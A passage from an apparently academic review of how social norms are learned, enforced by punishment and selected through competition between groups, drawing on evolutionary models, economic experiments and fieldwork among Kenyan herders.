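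*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* explains why learning from approval might be especially useful for causally opaque practices, where people learn little from the results themselves. A farmer whose crop fails cannot easily tell whether to blame his technique, the seed or the weather, but an experienced neighbour can frown as soon as the farmer plants badly. This feedback helps only if the neighbour means well and knows more than the farmer. The paper argues that people's interests in early human groups were aligned closely enough for this to work, for example when they hunted together and could all see who took too much.

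An account based on reinforcement still has to explain where the first standards came from, since approval can spread a norm only if someone already prefers one behaviour to another. Similarly, if children learn to think in terms of "must" from adults who already do, as Heyes proposes, her account still has to explain how anyone began to think that way.

Another objection is that natural selection should have made such a useful skill innate, because children who needed less teaching would have had an advantage. Heyes replies that this advantage would have been small if teaching was reliable and took little effort. She adds that even learning to fear snakes, a standard example of an evolved form of learning, seems to depend on snakes attracting attention rather than on a separate way of learning about them.

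Evidence that children grasp norms before experience could have taught them to would favour an inherited mechanism, whereas evidence that their progress depends on how much the people around them talk about and enforce rules would favour Heyes's account. Heyes cites a correlation between how often parents use verbs such as "must" and "should" and how often their children do. Shared genes could also explain that correlation, a problem that training studies would avoid.

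House and colleagues' results fit either view. The broad similarity across societies could come from an inherited programme of development, and the early response in Berlin and Phoenix could reflect more coaching by adults. House and colleagues did not record how often adults in each society instruct and correct children, so they could not check whether children respond to norms earlier where they receive more instruction.

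## How punishment keeps norms in place

Following a norm usually means giving something up, and people who have not internalised the norm will follow it only if they would lose more by breaking it. Suppose that each member of a group loses 1 unit by following a norm, and that every punisher fines anyone who breaks it 0.25 units.

| Punishers | Total fine for breaking the norm | Cost of following it | Cheaper choice |
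|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Break it |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 | Break it |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1 | No difference |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1 | Follow it |
| 10 | 2.50 | 1 | Follow it |

Suppose *k* people punish anyone who breaks a norm, each fine is *f*, and following the norm costs *c*. A person does better to follow the norm whenever *kf* is greater than *c*. If *c* is 1 and *f* is 0.25, this requires more than four punishers. The norm's benefit doesn't affect this condition. If the norm requires everyone to help clear an irrigation canal, someone who stays at home gets practically the same water as her neighbours, so the fines give her a reason to go but the water doesn't. Fines would give her an equally good reason to smash a pot every month, if that also cost her 1 and five neighbours punished anyone who refused.

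In *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992), Boyd and Richerson modelled people who follow a norm, punish those who break it, and punish those who fail to punish. If such people are common and punishment hurts its targets enough, no other strategy can displace theirs, whatever behaviour they enforce. A norm may therefore have lasted for centuries only because people punished those who broke it, so its age is not evidence that it benefits anyone.

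A norm can also take hold when most people would prefer a different one. In *Conditions for the Emergence of Shared Norms in Populations with Incompatible Preferences*, Helbing, Yu and colleagues (2014) simulated people who gained 1 from acting like the person they met and 0.5 from doing what they preferred. Four fifths of them preferred the same behaviour. But if only a quarter of this majority began by doing what they preferred, while nearly all of the minority did, the minority's behaviour became the norm. When people could also punish one another, punishing anyone who acted differently from themselves established a norm more effectively than punishing anyone who departed from the punisher's private preference. Some people who punished in the first way were enforcing a norm they disliked.

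### The second-order free rider

Punishing someone takes time and may provoke retaliation. Suppose that a punisher lives with 20 others and her payoff falls by 0.1 for each person she punishes.

| Share of the others who break the norm | People to punish | Cost to each punisher |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 2.00 |
| 50% | 10 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 2% | 0.4 on average | 0.04 |

Punishing all violators is twice the burden of following the norm when everyone breaks it, but almost no burden when the only violations are mistakes by 2 per cent of people.

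Punishing still leaves each punisher slightly worse off, by 0.04. A second-order free rider follows the norm but leaves the punishing to others, so she benefits from the same orderly group without losing the 0.04. If people copy those who do best, her behaviour will slowly spread until four or fewer punishers remain. People will then gain by breaking the norm again, and the norm will collapse.

Panchanathan and Boyd (2004), in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem*, point out that if nobody ever broke the norm by accident, punishers would have nobody to punish. They would then do exactly as well as second-order free riders, who follow the norm but don't punish others for breaking it, and selection would favor neither. Punishers do worse because people occasionally break the norm through forgetfulness or bad luck, and punishers then bear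 the burden of punishing them.

Punishers may benefit from punishing, for example by receiving a share of what the person they fined later contributes to the common pot. But Henrich and Boyd (2001) argue in *Why People Punish Defectors* that this can make punishment moderately common at most. They also criticise three other explanations. Some theorists leave punishment to the state, but people cooperated before states existed and still do where the state has little power. Some assume that punishers lose nothing by punishing, which is never quite true. Others suppose that people punish anyone who fails to punish a defector, then anyone who fails to punish that non-punisher, and so on for ever. Henrich and Boyd call this last idea coherent but think that it "seems like a mathematical trick".

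### A little conformity may be enough

Henrich and Boyd's own solution is that people copy the majority a little, as well as copying the successful. In the model described earlier, conformity could protect a norm only if following it required little sacrifice, and most cooperative norms require a lot. Punishing, however, requires very little sacrifice once nearly everyone follows the norm. Conformity too weak to maintain cooperation directly may therefore be strong enough to maintain punishment, which then maintains cooperation.

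In their model, learners give some weight to what is common and the rest to what pays. Without punishment, they would have to give more than half the weight to what is common for a cooperative norm to last. Henrich and Boyd consider this implausible, because people who conformed that strongly would never adopt anything new. With punishment, the weight required is roughly

(rate of mistakes × cost of punishing) / fine

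In the example this is 0.02 × 0.1 / 0.25, or 0.008, so people have to give less than 1 per cent of the weight to what is common. Even if they broke the norm by mistake 10 per cent of the time, they would need to give it only about 4 per cent.

If people conform even less than this, a second level of punishment can help, in which some people punish those who fail to punish. They have to act only when somebody has broken the norm and somebody else has failed to punish it. In a group of 20 whose members each make mistakes 2 per cent of the time, the chance that anyone breaks the norm is about one in three, so punishing at this second level lowers their payoff by only about 0.013. The loss shrinks with each further level, so at some level any tendency to conform, however weak, outweighs it. Stable punishment at that level makes punishing advantageous at the level below, and so on down to cooperation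 itself.

The argument works best in small groups. In a group of 200 with the same rate of mistakes, somebody breaks the norm almost every time, so punishing the non-punishers is nearly as burdensome as punishing the violators. Higher levels of punishment then add little, and conformity alone has to maintain the first level.

The model also leaves out the difficulty of learning to punish when nearly everyone follows a norm. Learners seldom see a violation, so they seldom see anyone punish one and can't easily copy the common response. They may have to learn it from stories and gossip about past offenders.

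Conformity and punishment can also maintain a norm together. If the penalties for breaking a norm add up to less than the burden of following it, people who cared only about payoffs would break it, but people with a moderate tendency to conform may still follow it. Henrich and Boyd suggest that this could be why Americans wait in line, vote, and pay more tax than the risk of a penalty warrants.

A group in which nobody cooperates and nobody punishes is also stable in this model, so Henrich and Boyd rely on competition between groups to explain why cooperation should spread.

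### Punishing by refusing to help

Some ways of punishing leave the punisher better off. In Panchanathan and Boyd's model, people first decide whether to contribute to a project that benefits their whole group. Then, in each of a series of rounds, one randomly chosen member needs help and the others can give it. Members called Shunners contribute to the project and refuse to help free riders, the people who did not contribute. A Shunner who refuses keeps what she would have given, and her reputation doesn't suffer because the free rider's reputation is bad.

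Second-order free riders are at a disadvantage here because they use resources to help everyone, including people in bad standing, whom Shunners don't help. Mistakes undermine other kinds of punishment but make this one more stable, since each mistake gives Shunners another chance to save resources by not helping.

In one of Panchanathan and Boyd's examples, contributing to the project lowers a member's payoff by 5. Helping another member lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 2. Groups have 100 members and last for 20 rounds on average. Over that time, a member in good standing can expect to gain about 18 from mutual help. She contributes because she would lose this gain if she didn't. As with fines, this incentive is the same whatever the project achieves, so the threat of exclusion could equally well make people contribute to a project that does harm.

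The model requires everyone to know how everyone else has behaved. Panchanathan and Boyd consider this essential, because earlier work shows that helping based on reputation cannot evolve when information is poor. People in the model cannot disagree about who did what, although villagers often do. The model also requires people to treat failure to contribute as worse than an ordinary failure to help. Failing to contribute ruins a person's reputation for life, whereas someone who fails to help can recover her good name by helping the next person.

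Shunning also has trouble getting started. Suppose people in a village already help one another but ignore who contributes to projects. The first Shunner contributes 5, then refuses to help her neighbours because they did not contribute. Her neighbours see only that she will not help decent people, so they stop helping her. Panchanathan and Boyd found that she fails even if small numbers of Shunners tend to live together, and that she does worse the longer the group lasts, because she has more help to lose. People who try to replace one project with another, such as preserving the forest instead of clearing it, face a similar problem.

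### Punishing together

A free rider may retaliate against a lone punisher but poses little threat to a large group. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) includes this difference in its model. In its main example, a lone punisher's expected cost is 1.5 times the cost of cooperating, and each punisher's cost falls with the square of the number who take part.

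| Punishers | Cost to each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.15 |

People who are willing to punish first signal this, at some sacrifice to themselves, and then punish only if enough others have signalled too. The sacrifice has to be large enough to deter people who would signal and then leave the punishing to others. In a group with too few punishers, those few lose only what they gave up to signal.

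This also changes the incentives for second-order free riding. Suppose people punish only if at least four are willing, and a group has exactly four willing punishers. If one of them drops out, nobody punishes, cooperation ends and she loses her share of its benefits. In a group with five, she could drop out and lose nothing. Selection therefore leads to a mixture in which some people punish and others only cooperate, free riding on the punishers without driving them out.

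Boyd, Gintis and Bowles modelled groups of 18 that interact 25 times on average. When group members were unrelated, rare punishers could not spread, because most of them signalled that they were willing to punish but found no partners. The result changed when members were slightly related, at a level of 0.07, the researchers' rough estimate for human foraging groups. Punishers who needed between one and three partners could then spread from very small numbers if cooperation produced four times what cooperators gave up, but not if it produced only twice as much. Where four of the 18 were enough to punish, groups achieved about two thirds of the gains possible with a higher threshold.

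These strategies are inherited, so the model concerns genetic evolution more directly than culture. It also assumes that only people who support cooperation punish. *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014) challenges this assumption. Free riders can gang up on critics just as easily as critics can gang up on them, so punishing as a group does not inherently favour the side that helps the group.

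Other models reduce the burden on punishers without requiring them to coordinate. In *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (2015), Krasnow, Delton and colleagues let punishers ignore some free riders, let free riders reform after punishment, and let people belong to several overlapping groups. Modest punishment could then evolve because it benefited the punisher. A woman who makes one lazy neighbour work harder benefits from his work for years, without having to discipline the whole village.

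People also differ in how easily they can punish. *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment in which players tacitly left the punishing to the strongest member of the group, who often did it even at a net loss. The paper suggests that centralised punishment could have begun this way. If this is right, a group may need only one person who is strong and willing, but that person will also have considerable influence over which norms the group enforces.

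### Punishment in the laboratory

All these models try to explain why people pay to punish. Price, Cosmides and Tooby (2002) cite experiments from 1986 onwards in which people did so, even when they were unlikely to meet the offender again and so could not expect to benefit if he reformed.

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2002. They put 240 students in Zürich into groups of four to play a public goods game. Each player had 20 tokens, and every token put in the common pot paid 0.4 tokens to each group member. In some rounds, players could see what the others had given and then pay to punish them. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target. The researchers changed the groups after every round so nobody met the same person twice.

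About 84 per cent of the students punished at least once, and in roughly three quarters of all acts of punishment, someone who had given more than average punished someone who had given less than average. In the last round with punishment, 78 per cent of players contributed at least 15 of their 20 tokens, while in the last round without it, 76 per cent contributed 5 or fewer. Since no two players met again, a punisher who made a free rider more generous helped only the free rider's next partners. Fehr and Gächter called this altruistic punishment and suggested that anger was the immediate motive.

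Punishment made people contribute more, but it did not necessarily make them better off. If a player spends two tokens to take six from someone else, the group loses eight. Each extra token contributed to the pot creates a surplus of only 0.6, so the punishment must bring in more than 13 extra tokens before the group gains from it. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles report that in experiments where players cannot coordinate, the total cost of punishment often exceeds the benefit of the extra cooperation. Groups that can communicate or coordinate often do much better.

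Students in Zürich may also be unusual, so in 2006 Joseph Henrich and colleagues studied a similar question in 15 societies. They tested 1,762 adults, including foragers, herders, small-scale farmers and American students. In one game, a player divided a sum of money between herself and a passive partner. A third person, who had received half that sum, could pay a fifth of her own money to take three times that amount from the first player, even though she had lost nothing in the division and would gain nothing by paying.

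In every society, people were more willing to punish as the division became less equal. How much they punished varied greatly, and societies that punished more tended to be more generous in a separate game without punishment. This suggests that willingness to punish unfairness is widespread and that local norms affect its strength. The link with generosity is less certain because it is a correlation among only 15 societies. The money also came from a researcher, and people may have different norms for sharing a windfall than for sharing food they have worked for.

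People sometimes punish cooperators as well as free riders. In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter reported a public goods experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. As in the 2002 experiment, players had 20 tokens each, and each token spent on punishment took three from the person punished, but groups of four stayed together for ten rounds. In several cities, players spent heavily on punishing people who had contributed at least as much as they had, which the researchers called antisocial punishment.

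Antisocial punishment, in which players punish cooperators, greatly affected contributions. When players could punish, they contributed 18 tokens on average in Boston, where they rarely punished cooperators, and fewer than 6 in Athens, where they often did. Some antisocial punishment was probably revenge, because players who had been fined in one round could guess that a high contributor was responsible. It was more common in countries with weaker norms of civic cooperation and less confidence in the rule of law. The option to punish therefore strengthens whatever behavior people in the group are inclined to enforce, as one would expect from Boyd and Richerson's model, and does not by itself produce cooperation.

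*Punishment*, a 2019 review, reports similarly mixed results. Free riders sometimes respond to light punishment but not to harsh punishment, and in one study they responded in early rounds but not in later ones. A meta-analysis of 18 societies found that punishment increased cooperation more in wealthy, high-trust societies than in poorer ones with less trust. It also found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. Most experiments in which punishment and cooperation go together prevent the target from retaliating, though people punished in real life often can.

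### Is costly punishment rare outside the laboratory?

In 2012, the philosopher Francesco Guala accepted that people will pay to punish others in experiments, but he doubted that such punishment sustains cooperation elsewhere. He reviewed the anthropological literature and found little evidence of individuals making a substantial sacrifice to punish a free rider on behalf of their group. People in small societies mostly gossip about offenders, mock them, avoid them or move away. These sanctions require very little sacrifice, and people usually act together when they punish more harshly.

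Fieldwork supports much of this description. Polly Wiessner analysed 308 conversations among the Ju/'hoansi, a people of the Kalahari who until recently lived mainly by foraging. They criticised and mocked one another freely but seldom became violent. They often did this as a group, so that no single person had to bear the offender's resentment. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles similarly conclude from ethnographies that people use gossip to find out whether others agree, hold back if punishment is unlikely to work, and rarely punish unless most of the group considers it legitimate.

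*Evaluating social contract theory in the light of evolutionary social science* summarises the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's view that hunter-gatherer groups are fairly equal because their members combine against anyone who seeks power, rather than because they lack ambition. The paper notes that organising such an alliance is itself a public good. Everyone in the camp is freer once somebody has organised the others against a bully, so each person has a reason to let somebody else do it.

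The main weakness in Guala's objection is that sanctions requiring little effort or risk reduce the second-order problem but do not remove it. Someone has to be the first to criticise a bad-tempered hunter, and a group that drives out an offender loses his labour and may make enemies of his relatives. *The punishment that sustains cooperation is often coordinated and costly*, a commentary by Samuel Bowles, Robert Boyd, Sarah Mathew and Peter Richerson, makes this reply to Guala. It argues that studies of societies without courts or police show that disciplining free riders is essential to cooperation and often requires some sacrifice from the punishers. It also argues that how people behave in experiments predicts how they cooperate in the field.

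Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld had provided some evidence for this in 2010, from Ethiopian groups that manage forests in common. They used an experiment to identify people who cooperate if others do. Groups with more of these people had healthier forests, and these people also spent more time patrolling for illegal felling. Patrollers give up hours they could spend on their own farms, which is the kind of sacrifice for enforcement that Guala thought was missing, although patrols are usually an organised duty.

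Guala's objection is right about the form punishment usually takes. Nobody in a village is in the position of an anonymous player who fines a stranger and never hears of it again. The experiments show that people are willing to make a sacrifice to punish, but they are poor evidence of how groups normally use that willingness or how much of it they need.

### Turkana warriors

The Turkana, who herd livestock in northern Kenya, are a good test of whether punishment can sustain dangerous, large-scale cooperation. They have no central political authority, but they regularly assemble large parties to raid neighbouring peoples for cattle. In *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare*, Mathew and Boyd (2011) examined a representative sample of 88 recent raids. Mathew spent nine and a half months in the field between 2008 and 2010, and interviewed nomadic herders in a town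 near the ethnic border because the surrounding settlements were too dangerous (*Supporting Information*).

In raids where the Turkana expected to fight, the average party had 315 warriors, drawn from many settlements. Each ran about a 1 per cent risk of death and gained 11 cattle on average. A warrior who hangs back greatly reduces his own risk but hardly affects the outcome of such a large battle. Most of the other warriors are neither his relatives nor people he sees from day to day, so kinship or the return of past favours is unlikely to keep him fighting.

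Mathew and Boyd found that the Turkana punish warriors who desert or behave like cowards. Community members criticise them, and in serious cases men of the warrior's own age group may beat him and make him pay a fine in livestock. The Turkana also condemn raids on other Turkana, so their norms of war benefit a people of several hundred thousand, not just the settlement or clan.

Critics have proposed the simpler explanation that men punish cowards out of self-interest, because a coward endangers those who fight next to him. They add that young men want to go raiding anyway, for the cattle and the status. Selfishness alone seems too weak to explain punishment in a party of 300, since a man who beats a coward may make an enemy for life while most of the benefit goes to the other 298. But the punishers come from the coward's own age group, men born within about four to seven years of one another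 who herd, travel and raid together, so they may well be next to him on the next raid. The Turkana evidence clearly shows that people punish free riders without a state, but it is less clear how far the punishers act against their own interests.

In *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, Mathew (2017) asked what the Turkana think of people who do not punish. She told adults stories about a fictional warrior who sees another man behave like a coward on a raid. Depending on the version, the warrior punished the coward appropriately, punished him too harshly, punished an innocent man or did nothing. She asked whether the warrior had done wrong, and whether the listener would criticise him, punish him, refuse to help him or refuse to let him marry into the family.

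Listeners disapproved much more of a warrior who did nothing than of one who punished appropriately. They disapproved even more of excessive or mistaken punishment. They also tended to consider punishment wrong if one man carried it out without consulting others, or if the punishers did not belong to the group whose duty it was. They judged a punished man who took revenge more harshly if he had deserved his punishment.

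People may prefer to punish together partly because each then bears less of the burden, as in the model by Boyd, Gintis and Bowles. Mathew argues that this cannot be the whole explanation, because people would then admire a man who took on the burden alone, whereas the Turkana regard him as a wrongdoer. Requiring people to agree before they punish also protects the group from the antisocial punishment that ruined cooperation in some of the laboratory groups.

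These norms about punishment appear to solve the second-order free rider problem by making punishment a duty. But Mathew heard of no real case in which the Turkana had directly punished someone for failing to punish. She suggests that such failures may be rare or hard to detect, or that mild consequences are enough because the duty is not very demanding. The example at the start of this section fits her suggestion about mild consequences, since a tiny loss of goodwill would outweigh a saving of 0.04. Still, the study measured what people said about imaginary warriors, and people often express more disapproval than they act on.

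Mathew also suggests that antisocial punishment might appear in experiments because norms about who may punish whom decay when police and courts enforce the rules instead. The study of 16 cities does not obviously support this, because antisocial punishment was rarer in countries with a stronger rule of law. But all 16 cities belonged to states, so the study could not compare people who live under central enforcement with people who do not.

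### Do norms tighten under threat?

If groups depend on punishment most when cooperation is most urgent, societies that have faced more danger should enforce their norms more strictly. Michele Gelfand and colleagues tested this idea in 2011. They called a culture tight if it has strong norms and tolerates few violations, and loose if it has weak norms and tolerates more. They surveyed 6,823 people in 33 countries about how many norms there were, how clear they were, and how strongly others reacted when someone broke them. Pakistan, Malaysia and Singapore were among the tightest countries, and Ukraine, Estonia and the Netherlands were among the loosest.

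*Where You Are Is Who You Are* summarises the main result, that countries with more ecological and historical threats had tighter cultures. Tight countries also tended to have denser populations and fewer natural resources. Gelfand argues that coordination matters more during an invasion, famine or epidemic, so groups that enforce norms strictly cope better. In the earlier example, a threat would increase the group's loss when people break the norm, which may lead more members to punish.

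Later studies found similar differences within countries. Mississippi and Alabama were the tightest American states, and California and Oregon were the loosest. *Coevolution of actions, personal norms and beliefs about others in social dilemmas* cites further work on 31 Chinese provinces and on non-industrial societies, as well as other possible causes of tightness. In China, tightness correlates with stricter government control and stronger religious practice. Worldwide, societies with a history of growing rice tend to be tighter, perhaps because farmers had to coordinate their labour and water use.

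These correlations cannot show that threat causes tightness. Neighbouring countries share religions, empires and crops as well as earthquakes and wars, so these 33 countries provide much less evidence than 33 unrelated countries would. A strict government might both tighten norms and remind people of past threats. The survey also asked people for their impressions of their country, and someone who says that others react strongly to a breach may never have seen them do it.

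The COVID-19 pandemic provided a better test, because a serious threat arrived almost everywhere within a few months. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic across 43 countries* (2024) used surveys of 30,431 people to compare answers from before the outbreak with answers from its early stages. Norms about washing hands became stricter, but most other norms hardly changed. Overall tightness fell slightly, as did how often people said they punished others.

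This counts against the idea that danger quickly makes people stricter about norms in general. People tightened the one rule that was obviously relevant to the disease and changed the others little. Threat could still shape cultures over generations, if groups with lax norms suffered more in each famine or war and their neighbours learned from it. That slower process would produce the same pattern across countries that Gelfand and colleagues found, but it would depend on how groups fare against one another rather than on how frightened people are.

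## How competition between groups selects among norms

Conformity and punishment can keep almost any norm in place once it is common, so they cannot explain why many lasting norms seem to help the groups that hold them. Fines can enforce canal repair and pot smashing equally well, but a village that repairs its irrigation canal will have more food than a neighbour that smashes pots. If the first village grows faster, wins more fights or attracts more settlers, canal repair will become more common in the region, even if neither village changes its rules. Researchers call this cultural group selection.

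### How a group's norms spread

Conquest is the most obvious way for a group's norms to spread. In the nineteenth century the Nuer, cattle herders in what is now South Sudan, took land from the neighbouring Dinka and absorbed many of them, who then lived as Nuer. A group can also expand peacefully. The Hutterites, a Christian communal group in North America, have grown quickly because they value large families and live apart from outsiders, so few of their children leave.

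People may also move to a group whose norms work better. In a 2006 experiment, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let people choose before each round of a public goods game whether to join a group that allowed punishment or one that did not. Only about a third chose the group with punishment at first. By the last of the 30 rounds, more than 90 per cent did, and contributions in the other group had collapsed.

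Finally, groups can copy neighbours who seem to be doing well. Rules are harder to copy than tools, because outsiders seldom see all the rules that make an institution work, and because nobody can try out a rule alone if it works only when most people follow it.

All these routes require lasting differences between groups. Migration tends to remove genetic differences, since newcomers keep their genes and have children with the locals. But newcomers can adopt local customs, and conformity and punishment encourage them to.

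### How different groups must be

Selection between groups may favour contributing to a common pot, while selection within them favours free riding. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, lets us compare the two effects.

Suppose that, within any one group, people who follow a norm are less successful than those who don't, by an amount *c*. Suppose also that a group in which everyone follows the norm is more successful per member than a group in which nobody does, by an amount *b* that already accounts for what the followers give up. A person's success is the number of people who learn from them if the trait is cultural, or the number of offspring they have if it is genetic.

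If people pass on the norm faithfully, its share of the population changes in proportion to the covariance between following it and having success. That covariance has one part between groups and another within them:

change in the norm's share ∝ *b* × *V*<sub>between</sub> − *c* × *V*<sub>within</sub>

Here *V*<sub>between</sub> is the variance between groups in the share of members who follow the norm, and *V*<sub>within</sub> is the average variance among members of the same group. The norm spreads if the first term is larger than the second. Let *F* be the share of the total variance that lies between groups, so that 1 − *F* lies within them. The condition becomes

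*b*/*c* > (1 − *F*)/*F*

For example, suppose 60 per cent of people follow a norm in one village and 40 per cent in another of the same size. The total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the variance between the villages is 0.1² = 0.01. *F* is therefore 0.04, and *b* must exceed 24 times *c*. Odouard and colleagues use the same two shares to explain why conformity strengthens group selection. With the same conformity as in the earlier example and no cost, the shares would reach about 90 and 10 per cent after 13 rounds. *F* would then be 0.64, and *b* would only have to exceed 0.56 times *c*.

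The public goods game shows how demanding the condition is. A lone free rider ends up with 10 tokens more than each contributor, so *c* is 10. Each player earns 10 tokens more when everyone contributes than when nobody does, so *b* is also 10. Contributing can therefore spread by group selection alone only if more than half the variation lies between groups.

Bell, Richerson and McElreath compared *F* for culture and for genes between neighbouring groups in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope* (2009). They measured culture with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their attitudes and beliefs, and found that *F* was roughly ten times as high for culture as for genes. Handley and Mathew measured *F* among herders in northern Kenya in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (2020). They also cite a genetic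 study of 27 adjacent ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The first two rows of the table use round numbers to illustrate the gap between genes and culture, and the other rows use measured values.

| Type of variation | *F* | *b*/*c* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Genes, illustrative value | 0.005 | 199 |
| Culture, illustrative value | 0.08 | 11.5 |
| Genes, highest value among the Congolese groups | 0.002 | 499 |
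| Culture, between Kenyan clans or territorial sections | 0.002 to 0.058 | 499 to 16 |
| Culture, between Kenyan ethnic groups | 0.087 to 0.215 | 10.5 to 3.7 |

Genetic group selection is very unlikely to explain cooperation in large groups, because it would require acts of self-sacrifice to benefit the group 199 times as much as they harm the individual, and few could. Cultural group selection might explain it, because the benefit would only need to be four or ten times the harm, which is plausible.

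These calculations average over many attitudes, whereas the condition depends on *F* for the particular norm that is costly to follow. Bell and colleagues thought their cultural figures were probably too low, according to Cognition and Culture's *The cultural group selection hypothesis*. But what people say in surveys can differ from what they do. In *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* (2020), Smith gives the example of the Mukogodo of Kenya, who say they prefer sons but invest more in their daughters.

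The condition also matters only if people who follow a norm do worse than group members who don't. If punishment removes the free riders' advantage, *c* is zero and any benefit to the group is enough for the norm to spread. *F* then affects only how fast it spreads. Many theorists now favour this version of the theory, in which groups enforce different rules and competition selects among them. In an older version, people copied costly behaviour because it was common, and groups of self-sacrificing members won. Smith considers the older version implausible because people copy selectively. In economic games they tend to copy high earners, who are often the most selfish players.

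### How long selection between groups takes

In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used ethnographers' records of small warring groups in New Guinea to estimate how fast competition between groups could spread a norm. Groups often disappeared after a defeat, though many of their members survived and joined other groups. From the rate at which groups disappeared, the researchers calculated that a norm that helped groups survive would take about 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most groups.

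A simplified calculation gives similar figures. Suppose each group without the norm has a 10 per cent chance of breaking up in every generation, and groups with the norm never break up. Surviving groups split to fill the empty places, with each type filling them in proportion to its share of the survivors. The norm will take about 42 generations to spread from a tenth of the groups to nine tenths, or just over 1,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years. If the chance of breaking up is 20 per cent, it will take about 500 years. The real process would be slower, because groups with useful norms sometimes lose wars too.

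The study shows how fast selection could work if norms decided which groups survived, but not that they did, since a group may also win because it has more men or better land. Even at its fastest, this process is too slow to explain norms that adapt to new conditions within a lifetime. Smith cites evidence that cooperation among foragers can change within a generation. Migration and imitation work faster than conquest, but he doubts they can explain such rapid adjustment to local conditions. The gradual growth of societies over the past ten thousand years leaves much more time for selection through war.

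### Kenyan herders and the limits of cooperation

The more two groups differ culturally, the more scope there is for selection between them, and the more their norms should favour helping insiders over outsiders. Handley and Mathew tested this prediction among the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, who compete for pasture and water and sometimes raid one another's herds. To measure cultural differences, they asked 759 people from nine clans whether they agreed with 49 statements about matters such as raiding, crime and family life.

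Participants also heard 16 short stories in which a person could help or harm a stranger, for example by sharing a well or stealing livestock. They said whether what the person did was right. Depending on the version, the stranger belonged to the same clan, another clan or another ethnic group. According to the statistical model, a rise in *F* from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the chance that someone would endorse cooperating. Support was highest for feeding a hungry woman or helping an injured man, and it also fell least in these stories as *F* rose. People were least willing to endorse trusting a stranger to sell a cow and bring back the money.

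Culture and distance are hard to separate in these data because *F* and the distance between groups had a correlation of 0.93. Handley and Mathew argue that distance does not explain the pattern of cooperation, because differences in norms about raiding predicted cooperation best and were less correlated with distance (0.63). But some of the stories were about raiding and theft, so the link between raiding norms and cooperation is partly expected.

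A more serious problem is that most stories about other ethnic groups did not name the group. The researchers gave nearly everyone who heard these stories the same value of *F*, an average over all six pairs of ethnic groups. The result therefore largely reflects a contrast between people's own ethnic group and outsiders in general. Many theories predict that people will favour their own group, including some that involve no selection between groups.

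The Rendille are an exception. Those who heard stories that named the Samburu endorsed cooperating with them more often than with another Rendille clan, even though the other clan was culturally closer. The Rendille are fewer and militarily weaker than the Samburu, and they depend on good relations with them. Handley and Mathew suggest that elders may have shaped this norm deliberately. If so, people can change the limits of cooperation when they see an advantage in it.

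Handley and Mathew reply that such foresight cannot explain the general pattern. Raiding causes about half of all deaths among adult men in one part of Turkana territory. The herders know how much they would gain from peace, and elders periodically try to negotiate it. Yet Turkana norms encourage raids on other ethnic groups, though they forbid raids on fellow Turkana. Selection between ethnic groups could explain why the prohibition covers only fellow Turkana. Another possible explanation is that no one can enforce a truce between ethnic groups. Each side would have to trust the other to punish its own raiders, so peace might fail even if everyone wanted it.

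### Moralising gods

A shared religion can lead people to trust strangers. Two traders who fear a god that sees and punishes cheating may deal honestly with each other even when nobody else is watching. *Implicit and explicit influences of religious cognition on Dictator Game transfers* describes the "Big Gods" hypothesis, which holds that cultures with powerful gods who cared about morality had more prosocial behaviour than cultures with weak or indifferent ones. If that behaviour helped these cultures form larger and more cooperative groups, belief in such gods could have spread by cultural group selection.

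In 2016 Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues tested whether such beliefs go with fairer treatment of strangers. Their 591 participants came from eight communities, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania and Tyvans in Siberia. Each participant privately allocated 30 coins between two cups. In one game, one cup was for the participant and the other for a distant stranger of the same religion. For each coin, participants silently chose a cup and then rolled a die, whose colour determined whether the coin should go into that cup or the other. Nobody could detect cheating on a single roll, but honest players would put 15 coins in each cup on average.

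People put more coins in the distant stranger's cup if they believed that their god knew more about human behaviour and punished it more. This supports the psychological part of the hypothesis, but it is a correlation, and people with such beliefs may differ in other ways. It cannot show that groups with moralising gods expanded at the expense of others. That requires historical evidence, particularly that belief in these gods came before the large societies it supposedly helped to create.

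In a 2019 *Nature* paper, Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues used Seshat, a historical databank, to compare 414 societies over the past ten thousand years. They found that moralising gods usually appeared after the largest increases in social complexity, not before them. On this evidence, such gods could not have helped to create large societies, though they might have helped to hold them together.

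Critics led by Bret Beheim, some of whom had developed the Big Gods hypothesis, then found that Whitehouse and colleagues had treated unknown cases as evidence of absence. For more than half of the records, historians did not know whether a society had moralising gods, and the analysis counted these societies as having none. If people worshipped such a god for a thousand years but left texts only from the last four hundred, this method would date the god six hundred years too late. Small early societies were the least likely to leave texts, so the error favoured the conclusion that moralising gods came after social complexity. When the critics treated the missing cases differently, the data no longer supported that conclusion, and Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the paper in 2021.

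They later published new analyses, using revised data and more detailed measures of belief, which again suggested that moralising religion did not drive the growth of complex societies. Instead, warfare between groups, supported by productive farming and other resources, appeared to drive both moralising religion and social complexity. Competition between groups may therefore have been important even if moralising gods did not give some groups their advantage. The dispute is hard to settle because the crucial evidence concerns beliefs in societies that left little or no writing.

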